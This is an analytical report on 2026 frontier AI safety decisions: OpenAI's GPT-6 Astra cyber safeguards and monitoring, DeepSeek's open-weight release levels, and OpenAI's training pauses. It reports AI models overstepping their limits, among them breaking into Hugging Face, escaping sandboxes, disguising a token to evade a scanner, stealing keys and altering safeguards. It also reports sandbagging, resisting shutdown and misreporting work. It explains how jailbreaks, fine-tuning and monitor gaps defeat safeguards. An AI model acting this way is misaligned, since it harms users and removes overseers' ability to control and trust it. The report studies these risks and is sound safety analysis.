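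On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before after several days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. Separately, it paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

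It is unclear whether this satisfied the instruction to halt. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. It can argue that the August controls were the specification the framework asked for, so each project had to stop only until it complied. A stricter reader could answer that a list of security measures is not a standard, and that OpenAI should have written the standard before it had a model to apply it to. Because the 2025 text didn't specify what the standard had to contain, an outsider can't show that either reading is wrong.

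OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on 1 September, announced the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient. On 3 September, OpenAI released the model first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defenders. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI published most of its test results on the day of release. A few outside organisations had tested the model by then, but everyone else saw the evidence only after the decision.

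The threshold did make a practical difference. On 22 September OpenAI announced two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rated both High and gave them the previous generation's safeguards, while only Astra had to have the new ones.

### How dangerous Astra is

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark built from 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working exploit. But older flaws may appear in its training data, so it may have memorized some answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such case, in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one instead.

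OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate on this set was 31.5%, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol. Part of Astra's drop may come from the scoring, because ExploitBench gives full credit if one attempt in five succeeds. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws that were not part of the test.

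ExploitBench gives the model a description of the flaw, but the Critical threshold concerns finding new flaws. To test that, OpenAI's security experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of a build of the browser that lacked some of the public version's protections. It needed another 12 hours to break out of the public version. On a hardened configuration of the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

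Results from Irregular, an outside security lab, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI could have argued for a High rating, but it chose the stricter one. That was the right choice given the doubt, because a test shows only the least a model can do, and someone with better tools or more patience may get more out of it.

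### Safeguards against malicious users

OpenAI considers two ways Astra could cause severe harm. A malicious user could direct it to do so, or it could take harmful actions that nobody authorised.

Training the model to refuse is the innermost safeguard against malicious users. With the other safeguards switched off, Astra refused 91.5% of the time on a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

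OpenAI also runs classifiers alongside the model. Some sort conversations by topic. Others look for patterns in the model's internal computations that suggest it is about to produce something harmful, and hold back the answer while a second system checks it. Suspicious material goes to a slower AI model that can block the response. OpenAI can also make the model refuse more requests from a suspicious account, or ban the account.

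OpenAI offers access to Astra in tiers. With ordinary access, Astra completes only 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, the tier for verified defenders, it completes 92%. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, it completes 7.4% with ordinary access and 76.9% with Blue. Blue still has restrictions, and Astra fully completed just 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests under it. For the most advanced defensive work, OpenAI began with a small group of testers and planned to widen access to Blue afterwards. Individual Blue users must turn on extra account security, because anyone who took over a vetted account would gain its access.

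The aim is much the same as that of the head start in Anthropic's Glasswing, but OpenAI released a general version almost immediately, so its safeguards had to be ready from the start.

### Why one layer is not enough

An attacker who meets a refusal can try again. Suppose each attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals. The chance that n attempts all fail is 0.915^n, so the chance of at least one success is

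1 − 0.915^n

The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.491, or about 51%. For twenty attempts it is 83%. The 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate runs from 88.4% to 94.4%, so an attacker could need from about six to twelve attempts for an even chance of success. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, two attempts give a 65% chance. Astra is much better, but on this measure alone the improvement would delay a determined attacker by minutes.

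OpenAI describes refusal as one layer among several. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifiers act as a second layer and miss one in twenty of the harmful answers that get past the refusals. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.085 × 0.05, or 0.425%, and an attacker would need about 163 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

Making that many attempts would also give OpenAI time to notice the account. If each failed attempt had a 5% chance of getting the account banned, the attacker would have only about an 8% chance of succeeding before losing it. But with eight or nine accounts, the chance of success would be back to roughly 50%. Bans therefore do little unless OpenAI can stop people from opening new accounts or taking over someone else's.

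Multiplying the rates also assumes that the layers fail independently. A malicious request that looks like honest security work may get past both the model and the classifiers. If both layers always failed on the same requests, the success rate would still be 8.5% per attempt. OpenAI tries to reduce this overlap, for example by training refusals separately from the classifiers in biology.

Attacking the complete system gives better evidence than multiplying separate rates together. Four private companies tried to jailbreak Astra with its safeguards on, and could see more about why their attempts failed than an ordinary user can. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches, which could use the model's private reasoning, found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits. The company took measures against them but accepts that others probably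 exist.

To cause a catastrophe, an amateur would also need many useful answers in a row and would risk exposure with each one, so the layered safeguards should work fairly well against amateurs. But state hackers can divide an operation into steps that each look harmless and spread them over many accounts, a tactic that OpenAI includes in its threat model. The published tests provide much less evidence of how well the safeguards would work against state hackers.

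### When the model oversteps by itself

Vetting customers doesn't help if the model starts an attack that nobody asked for. The main protection against this is Astra's tendency to stay within its authorized scope, meaning the actions an agent is permitted to take and the systems it is permitted to access.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI developed a test that gave models very hard hacking exercises and placed decoy targets in the surrounding infrastructure, where a model could steal the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the decoys in about 56% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the exercises without cheating. OpenAI did not train Astra on decoys built to resemble this test, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks. The absence of attacks is evidence of a low failure rate only in situations like those tested, and the test used just two decoy services. Six days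 after release, OpenAI expanded the system card's warning that such results do not establish reliability in other settings.

Other tests found failures. In simulated office work, Astra looked for a way round barriers such as "access denied" messages in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given Codex, its coding agent, using simulated tools. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra, or about one task in 1,600, and 73 times for Sol. In one case Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without permission. In another it altered a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, concludes that Astra behaved better in the settings OpenAI tried, which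 does not show that it will respect its scope everywhere.

As a backup, a separate AI system monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a task. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then have to review the action before work continues, while a task run through the developer interface stops. This falls short of supervised deployment because the monitor runs alongside the agent without approving each step in advance, so damage can occur before it reacts. For some developer requests, it also cannot pause the work and can only raise an alert.

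### The UK institute's simulation

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested whether Astra would attack open-source projects outside a hacking exercise without being asked. Such supply-chain attacks reach their victims through software the victims rely on. The exercises were difficult and the internet appeared to be available, but the whole environment was simulated, so no real project was harmed. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%), according to the system card OpenAI published at release. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, UK AISI reported that Astra did this more often than previous OpenAI models.

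The institute had reason to look for this behaviour because an earlier evaluation with live internet access had led to 19 incidents. According to OpenAI, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models.

Astra did far better than Sol on the decoys, yet here it did worse than OpenAI's earlier models. One possible explanation is that it obeys stated rules better than it works out unstated ones. In support of this, AISI also found that Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. But the decoy test also relied on an unstated rule, and Astra passed, so this can't be the whole explanation. Part of the difference from earlier models may be skill, since a weaker model is less able to carry out such an attack. The finding gives customers a reason to write explicit limits into an agent's instructions.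 It also matters for OpenAI's argument, because a perfect score on one test of scope may predict little about the next.

The result may overstate the danger. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and if it attacks only when it has correctly recognised one, the test tells us less about how it would act in the real world. AISI was still investigating this. It noted that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope. A model that attacks only when it believes its target is simulated could therefore still attack a real one.

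### A model that is harder to monitor

The monitor has to catch any case where Astra oversteps, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor relies partly on the model's chain of thought, the text it writes to work through a problem before answering or acting. Astra tends to write less of this text and has more control over what it writes. When OpenAI gave the models arbitrary instructions about how their reasoning should read, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1%. Astra also depends less on written reasoning. AISI estimated that, without any, Astra had a 50% chance of solving competition maths problems that require about 31 minutes' work. For Sol, the estimate was under 4 minutes.

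The loss may not matter much for blatant attacks. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the decoys, a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, is much harder to detect. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on coding tasks and to conceal it, and the first stage of its production monitor caught only 2.1% of cases. The company wrote that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried this. These tests show that Astra can sandbag when told to, but not whether it would do so on its own. Even so, OpenAI relies on test scores to rate Astra below High for self-improvement and below Critical for biology, and those ratings are less certain if the model could hide what it can do.

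Astra also frequently generates statements that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such statements in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo found very little misbehaviour but judged that this result was not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

OpenAI answers that the main protection is the model's good behaviour, which has improved, and that monitoring is an additional protection. It has promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it has not said where that limit is.

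### From better to sufficient

The case for release is reasonably good on misuse, at least by people without a state's resources, because the complete set of safeguards held when outsiders attacked it. The case is weaker on unauthorized actions, because most of the evidence compares Astra with its predecessor, Sol, and a model can improve on its predecessor and still be too risky.

The comparison does not even show that the risk went down. Expected harm depends on how often a model oversteps and how much harm it can do when it does. Astra drew 53% fewer serious flags than Sol in the Codex simulation. But in another OpenAI test, on software similar to what the company uses to contain its models, Astra broke through 10 of 22 targets and Sol only one. If, for illustration, oversteps became half as common but each was ten times as likely to end in a real breach, breaches would be five times as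 common.

OpenAI has not published the minimum results its safeguards had to reach. Its system card summarises an internal report and leaves out details that could help attackers. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold details of how a filter works, but publishing the minimum results would help them little. Without those minimums, outsiders cannot tell whether a 91.5% refusal rate passed easily or barely, or how heavily AISI's simulation results, which OpenAI had before the release, counted against Astra.

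OpenAI has also not set precise conditions for loosening the limits. It expects its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security work, and plans to expand Daybreak as its filters become more precise and its identity checks stronger, but it has given no figure or date for this. The framework's passage on safeguards commits OpenAI to a review if they appear not to be working, but doesn't specify any result that would make OpenAI withdraw a model.

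## DeepSeek's policy: when a model's weights may be published

Most of the protections around GPT-6 Astra run on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI can block a request, close an account or repair a faulty filter. The Chinese company DeepSeek became known for models that anyone can download, and a downloaded model lacks such protections. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy for deciding which future models it will release as open weights.

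Publishing weights therefore calls for a stricter test than offering a service. Publication is also permanent, whereas a developer that is unsure can wait and publish later. If someone finds a jailbreak for a hosted model, the operator can fix it for every user at once, but it can't fix the copies of published weights that other people hold. People also keep finding better ways to use old models, by connecting them to new tools or training them further, so the developer has to estimate what strangers will be able to do with the model years from now.

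Open weights also appeal to users because access to them is hard to take away. In June, after a US government order, customers around the world lost access to Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks. A government can't so easily cut off a model that already runs on a company's own machines. DeepSeek gives similar reasons for staying with open weights: users can keep their data on their own machines and depend less on any one supplier, and outside researchers can inspect the model.

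### Three levels, four areas

DeepSeek assesses each model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. For each risk, it compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the frontier models that other companies offer only through services they control. The result is one of three levels, which Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes as follows.

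| Level | Ability in the area | Condition for publishing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | DeepSeek analyses the risk against its red lines, adds protections, and its ethics committee approves |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | The analysis shows a documented margin of safety below the red lines, and the committee approves |

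A red line is the level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The margin of safety is the distance between that line and the residual risk.

According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek sets the level separately for each area, regardless of a model's overall ranking. A model that is mediocre at most tasks but exceptional at hacking would be L3 for cyberattacks. This is sensible because an attacker could still use the model's hacking ability even if it did other tasks poorly.

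The evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in the planned release channel reduce the risk enough. For L2 models, DeepSeek must favour protections that still work after release and consider releasing the model in stages, according to a Chinese account, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026).

DeepSeek approves hosted access and the publication of weights separately, so it may offer a model through its website and programming interface while refusing to publish the weights, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). It tests every candidate for open release with the service's filters switched off, because anyone who downloaded the weights could run the model that way. If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can delay the release, substitute another version or limit the dangerous ability, and it must assess a reworked model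 again (Antipov, 2026, *Даже DeepSeek испугалась собственных нейросетей. Самые мощные могут больше не увидеть свет*).

Under the L3 rule, whoever wants to publish a model's weights must provide evidence of a margin, or the weights stay private. But DeepSeek has not yet named a model that it will withhold. Open models have trailed closed ones by some months on cyber tasks, so the rule may seldom apply to those tasks unless DeepSeek catches up. Most of its leading models would more likely fall under L2, so the quality of the L2 review matters more in practice than the more publicized L3 rule.

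### Marginal risk

DeepSeek's levels are largely a way of estimating marginal risk, which is a difference between two amounts of expected harm:

marginal risk = harm if the developer publishes − harm if it does not

The second term is the harder one to estimate, because nobody will observe the world it describes if the release goes ahead. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a procedure for estimating the difference. An analyst names the threat, then works out how large it already is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then gathers evidence of what open models add, estimates how hard the addition would be to defend against, and states the assumptions made. The paper compared published research on misuse with this list and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added.

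The risk added by a release also depends on which existing models an attacker could use instead. A closed model with the same ability is a poor substitute if its operator filters requests and bans accounts. The first open model to match the best closed models could therefore add a great deal of risk, even though the ability is not new. This is a good reason for DeepSeek to be strictest at L3. If an equally capable open model is already available, a new one adds much less risk, though it may still add some because it could be cheaper to run or easier to adapt.

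The benefit of withholding a model also depends on how soon a competitor will publish an equivalent. For example, if publishing a model would lead to ten extra serious cyberattacks a month, and a competitor will publish an equivalent in five months regardless, withholding it would prevent about 50 attacks. That is fewer than opponents of publication fear, but more than people assume when they give the common reply that "someone else will do it anyway".

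### How the levels can drift upwards

Because DeepSeek compares its models with others that keep improving, its levels allow the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. Suppose each model gets a score for hacking ability, and closed and open models both gain ten points a year.

| Year | Closed frontier | Best open model so far | New open model | Level of the new model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
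| 1 | 80 | 60 | 70 | L2 |
| 2 | 90 | 70 | 80 | L2 |
| 3 | 100 | 80 | 90 | L2 |

The new model is in the middle level every year, but the second year's model, which scored 80, would have been L3 a year earlier. If an amateur needs a model that scores 85 to shut down a hospital's network, the third release makes that possible, even though it has the same position relative to other models as the first release did.

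DeepSeek's policy partly protects against small increases in risk adding up over several releases. At L2, the company must also compare the risk with a red line, and if that line corresponds to a score of 85, the third model fails. According to 程, DeepSeek also records each release's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk, which could at least help it notice when small increases have added up.

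The protection is weakest at L1. If a careless competitor publishes a model that scores 95, DeepSeek's model, at 90, falls below the strongest open model and drops to L1, where the policy requires the standard assessment without the red-line analysis. DeepSeek's model can then pass even though it is more capable than the amateur needs. The red lines could also change, since DeepSeek bases them mainly on expert judgment and on an international discussion that is still developing, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

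A restriction can also end because other models have improved, without any new evidence that the restricted model is safe. A model withheld at L3 moves to L2 as closed models improve, and to L1 once another company publishes the weights of a stronger model.

### Does withholding protect anyone?

Defenders of open release would say the L1 case is right, because an attacker can download the competitor's 95-point model. In their view, withholding the 90-point one protects no one and deprives researchers and small companies of a useful tool.

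This argument is mostly persuasive when the stronger model is already public, and much less so when a developer only expects someone else to publish. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and releasing either one would raise the number of serious attacks from 100 to 150 a year. Each can say that its own release adds nothing because the other will publish. Both then publish, and the 50 extra attacks happen even though each company estimated its marginal risk at zero. If neither had relied on the other's release, they might have prevented all 50.

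DeepSeek's levels avoid the worst version of this mistake because they compare a model with existing ones. But the policy still lets a company's least careful competitor partly set its safety standard. A better rule for L1 would keep the red-line analysis and let DeepSeek publish a model above the line only if it could show that the model gives attackers nothing they can't already get. DeepSeek would have to do some testing, but the rule would rarely stop a release that is truly redundant.

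### OpenAI's worst-case test

Testing a model with only the service's filters switched off understates the worst that open weights can do, because the model's trained refusals are still in place. Someone who has the weights can remove those refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on material they choose. They can also train it to get better at the harmful task.

OpenAI tested for both before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had postponed the release in July to allow more safety tests, saying that OpenAI couldn't take the weights back afterwards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. The researchers acted as a skilled attacker with a large budget. They trained the model to stop refusing, then used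 reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to make it as capable as they could. For biology, they gave it a web browser and tasks related to creating a threat. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises.

Even after this training, the model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's High threshold in both areas. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open models, but not by enough to advance the field much. These findings contributed to the decision to publish.

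OpenAI thus made two arguments, one about absolute danger, using the High threshold, and one about marginal risk, using a comparison with open models. The first is the more important safeguard against drifting standards, because OpenAI's threshold doesn't rise when a competitor publishes something reckless. Under DeepSeek's levels, the biology result might have made gpt-oss an L2 model.

No developer can make this test fully account for future attacks. OpenAI has more skill and computing power than almost any criminal group, so its result in August 2025 was probably close to the most an attacker could achieve then. But the weights will still be available when fine-tuning is cheaper and people know more techniques, so it is sensible to require a wide margin below the threshold at release. DeepSeek asks for a margin at L3, but if its tests only switch off the filters and leave the refusals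 intact, the margin will look wider than it is.

### Meta's change of wording

Meta also publishes some models openly, and the current version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* relies less on comparison with competitors. Meta asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario that could end in catastrophe. If so, Meta will develop or deploy the model only after defining, implementing and validating safeguards.

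The first version of the framework, from 2025, reserved its most serious level for a model that would "uniquely enable" such a scenario, which was a very demanding form of the marginal test. A model that made an attack ten times easier could meet the test under the new wording, but would not have met it under the old wording if the attacker had another, slower way to succeed.

Meta still compares each model with a "reference class" of similar ones, its own and other companies', but it uses the comparison to anticipate risks and choose tests. Its threshold therefore doesn't rise automatically with the competition. The drawback is that Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk has to decide what "substantially" means.

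Meta generally measures the initial risk on a version without safeguards. It promises to update its published risk report if it later makes a closed model open. Like DeepSeek, Meta accepts that a model can be too dangerous to publish even if it is safe enough to host.

### Removing the dangerous ability

Instead of withholding a model, a developer can publish one that lacks the dangerous ability. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, according to the Actualno article. If a model still has the skill and has only learned to refuse, fine-tuning can quickly undo the refusal, so the developer has to keep the model from acquiring the skill.

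The main public test of that idea is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. For some of them, they first filtered the training data to remove text that might help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a small AI classifier to examine the flagged ones more closely. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

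The filtered models did badly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats (a token is a word or part of a word). The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps. Earlier methods, meant to suppress the knowledge after a model has learned it, had usually failed within a few dozen steps.

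This is the most encouraging result in the debate over open weights, since the protection is part of the file and the user can't simply switch it off. It has several limits:

- The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in front of them, for example through a search tool. Filtering removes what a model remembers and leaves its ability to understand a document. An attacker with the right papers could get much of the help back.
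- The models were small, and the tests measured knowledge with exam-style questions. A much larger model might work out missing facts from ordinary biology.
- Somebody with more data and computing power than the researchers could probably teach the knowledge again.

It is also unclear how well the method would work for hacking. Dangerous biology is a fairly narrow subject that most users never need. But a model learns to find flaws in software largely by learning how software works, so filtering out everything useful to an attacker would leave it bad at programming. Alibaba and Tencent may therefore have to choose between a modest reduction in hacking ability and a serious loss of ordinary coding ability.

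Removing a skill from a model also takes it away from defenders, and a company that publishes weights can't vet its users as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do. The company could host the full model for approved defenders and publish a version without the skill. DeepSeek approves each channel separately, so its policy would allow this.

### Who checks the margin

DeepSeek sets its own red lines, estimates its own residual risk and decides whether the margin between them is large enough. The ethics committee has at least seven members, who come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts. The business journalist 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that AI companies will always keep their safety promises when these conflict with commercial interests. This doubt is reasonable, because DeepSeek only has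 to document the L3 margin internally. DeepSeek does promise to publish a model card with every general-purpose model, including a summary of test results and the reasons for the release. Outsiders could then criticise the reasoning, though they may not see the full analysis.

The promise is an improvement on the company's record. In 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* cited a source who said DeepSeek had tested its models for frontier risks, and reported that the company had not published the results. When DeepSeek released its v3.2 model later that year, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign of safety tests before release. Its peers rarely published safety results either. The research firm SemiAnalysis found such results for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers, Actualno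 reported.

DeepSeek has now paid an outside safety organisation, Concordia AI in Beijing, to assess the August version of its V4 Pro model. According to Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed and ran the tests itself, DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings, and the two agreed on the fee in advance. Those are good terms, but Concordia also has a formal cooperation agreement with DeepSeek, so it has some interest in keeping the relationship.

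According to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*, Concordia found that the model had only limited ability to self-replicate or deceive its creators. But it resisted attempts to shut it down in some test scenarios. The model was considerably safer than the April version, though Concordia warned that the improvement depended on safeguards that a skilled attacker could get round. This is a serious concern for open weights, because an attacker can work on a private copy for as long as necessary without anyone noticing.

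The safety company Fangcun AI reached a similar verdict on DeepSeek's later 4.1 version, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. It found large improvements, but also cases where the model prioritized finishing a task over following its restrictions. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, pointed out that outsiders can examine open-weight models more thoroughly than closed ones.

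Concordia published its assessment in late November, more than three months after DeepSeek released the model. In early November, Tencent had two safety companies, Fangcun and Alice, assess its Hy4 model before it published the weights. Tencent's order is better because the developer can still keep the weights private if an outside tester finds a serious problem.

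## GPT-6.1 Astra: holding back a model because of how it behaves

Developers set most of the limits described so far because criminals might misuse a capable model. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, because of how the model itself behaved. In tests, it was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope and at telling users truthfully what it had done. Such faults can harm even honest customers who make harmless requests.

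By then, OpenAI had interrupted its work three times in 2026 because of what its models did during internal use, testing or training.

### A model built for long tasks

One interruption concerned a general-purpose model that could work on a single problem for very long periods. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, reports that earlier models usually stopped when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept looking for a way past them.

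In one test, OpenAI set the unreleased model to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's rules called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then used it to post on GitHub as the contest required. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but several other contestants had already seen the method and used it in record-setting entries of their own.

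In another case, the model tried to retrieve solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a security scanner blocked its access token, the model disguised the token so the scanner would not recognise it. It stated this purpose both to the user and in its reasoning. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a control that approves actions one at a time was badly suited to catching the plan.

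OpenAI paused internal access to this one model. The company turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it until the user has checked what is happening. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had failed. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One of the missed actions was a command to shut down every process the model could stop on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating was partly due to luck.

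OpenAI restored limited access based on that evidence. When it published its account several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards.

### The pauses after Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) traced OpenAI's subsequent training slowdown to an unreleased model.

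OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company fairly soon restored a more restricted way of executing code, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned RL run for longer. It continued smaller training runs and evaluations, partly to gather evidence on whether the large run would be safe.

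OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after its new safety and security requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. Before proceeding, it had also wanted "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model behaves as intended, but it gave no figure for how much would be enough.

The break-in exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which had concentrated on internal deployment and frontier RL training and had not covered all other runs in which models used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools by any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. As with the misuse filters on GPT-6 Astra, detectors pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough AI investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected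 to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

The rule about pausing also addresses a problem that researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI had pointed out in June. They examined what the leading developers had published about their own use of coding agents and found no named person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). OpenAI's rule gives the job of pausing a model to the on-call safety, security and research teams.

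Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause", and he wanted governments to stop the creation of such systems. OpenAI could use its pause to fix a faulty test environment, but the pause could not settle whether anyone should build the next model.

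### The pause of 20 September

On 20 September a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and it queried a public chatbot. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), OpenAI's new monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

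OpenAI paused training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. It promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *OpenAI trì hoãn mô hình mới nhất*. That condition left the decision entirely to OpenAI, since nobody outside the company can measure its confidence.

The pause lasted 11 days. Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training and internal use on 1 October. Its frontier models now train without a live internet connection. To test the new barriers, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out, and they found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. OpenAI says it fixed them.

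The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The case for resuming depended on the monitors, so it would have been better to have the patches verified first.

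In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI built it into the system that runs the models, so it does not depend on each project having a working off switch. This directly fixes what failed in September. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. If the August timetable still applies, raising an alert and deciding how to respond could take an hour in total.

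### What the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The September pause did not cover this model, which the company treated as a separate case.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model had improved in some ways, including being less likely to avoid tasks. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that it had not met the required standard for staying within its authorized scope or for telling the user what it had done. Jain also said that the model had become more persistent, which OpenAI had to balance against the risk of unauthorized actions.

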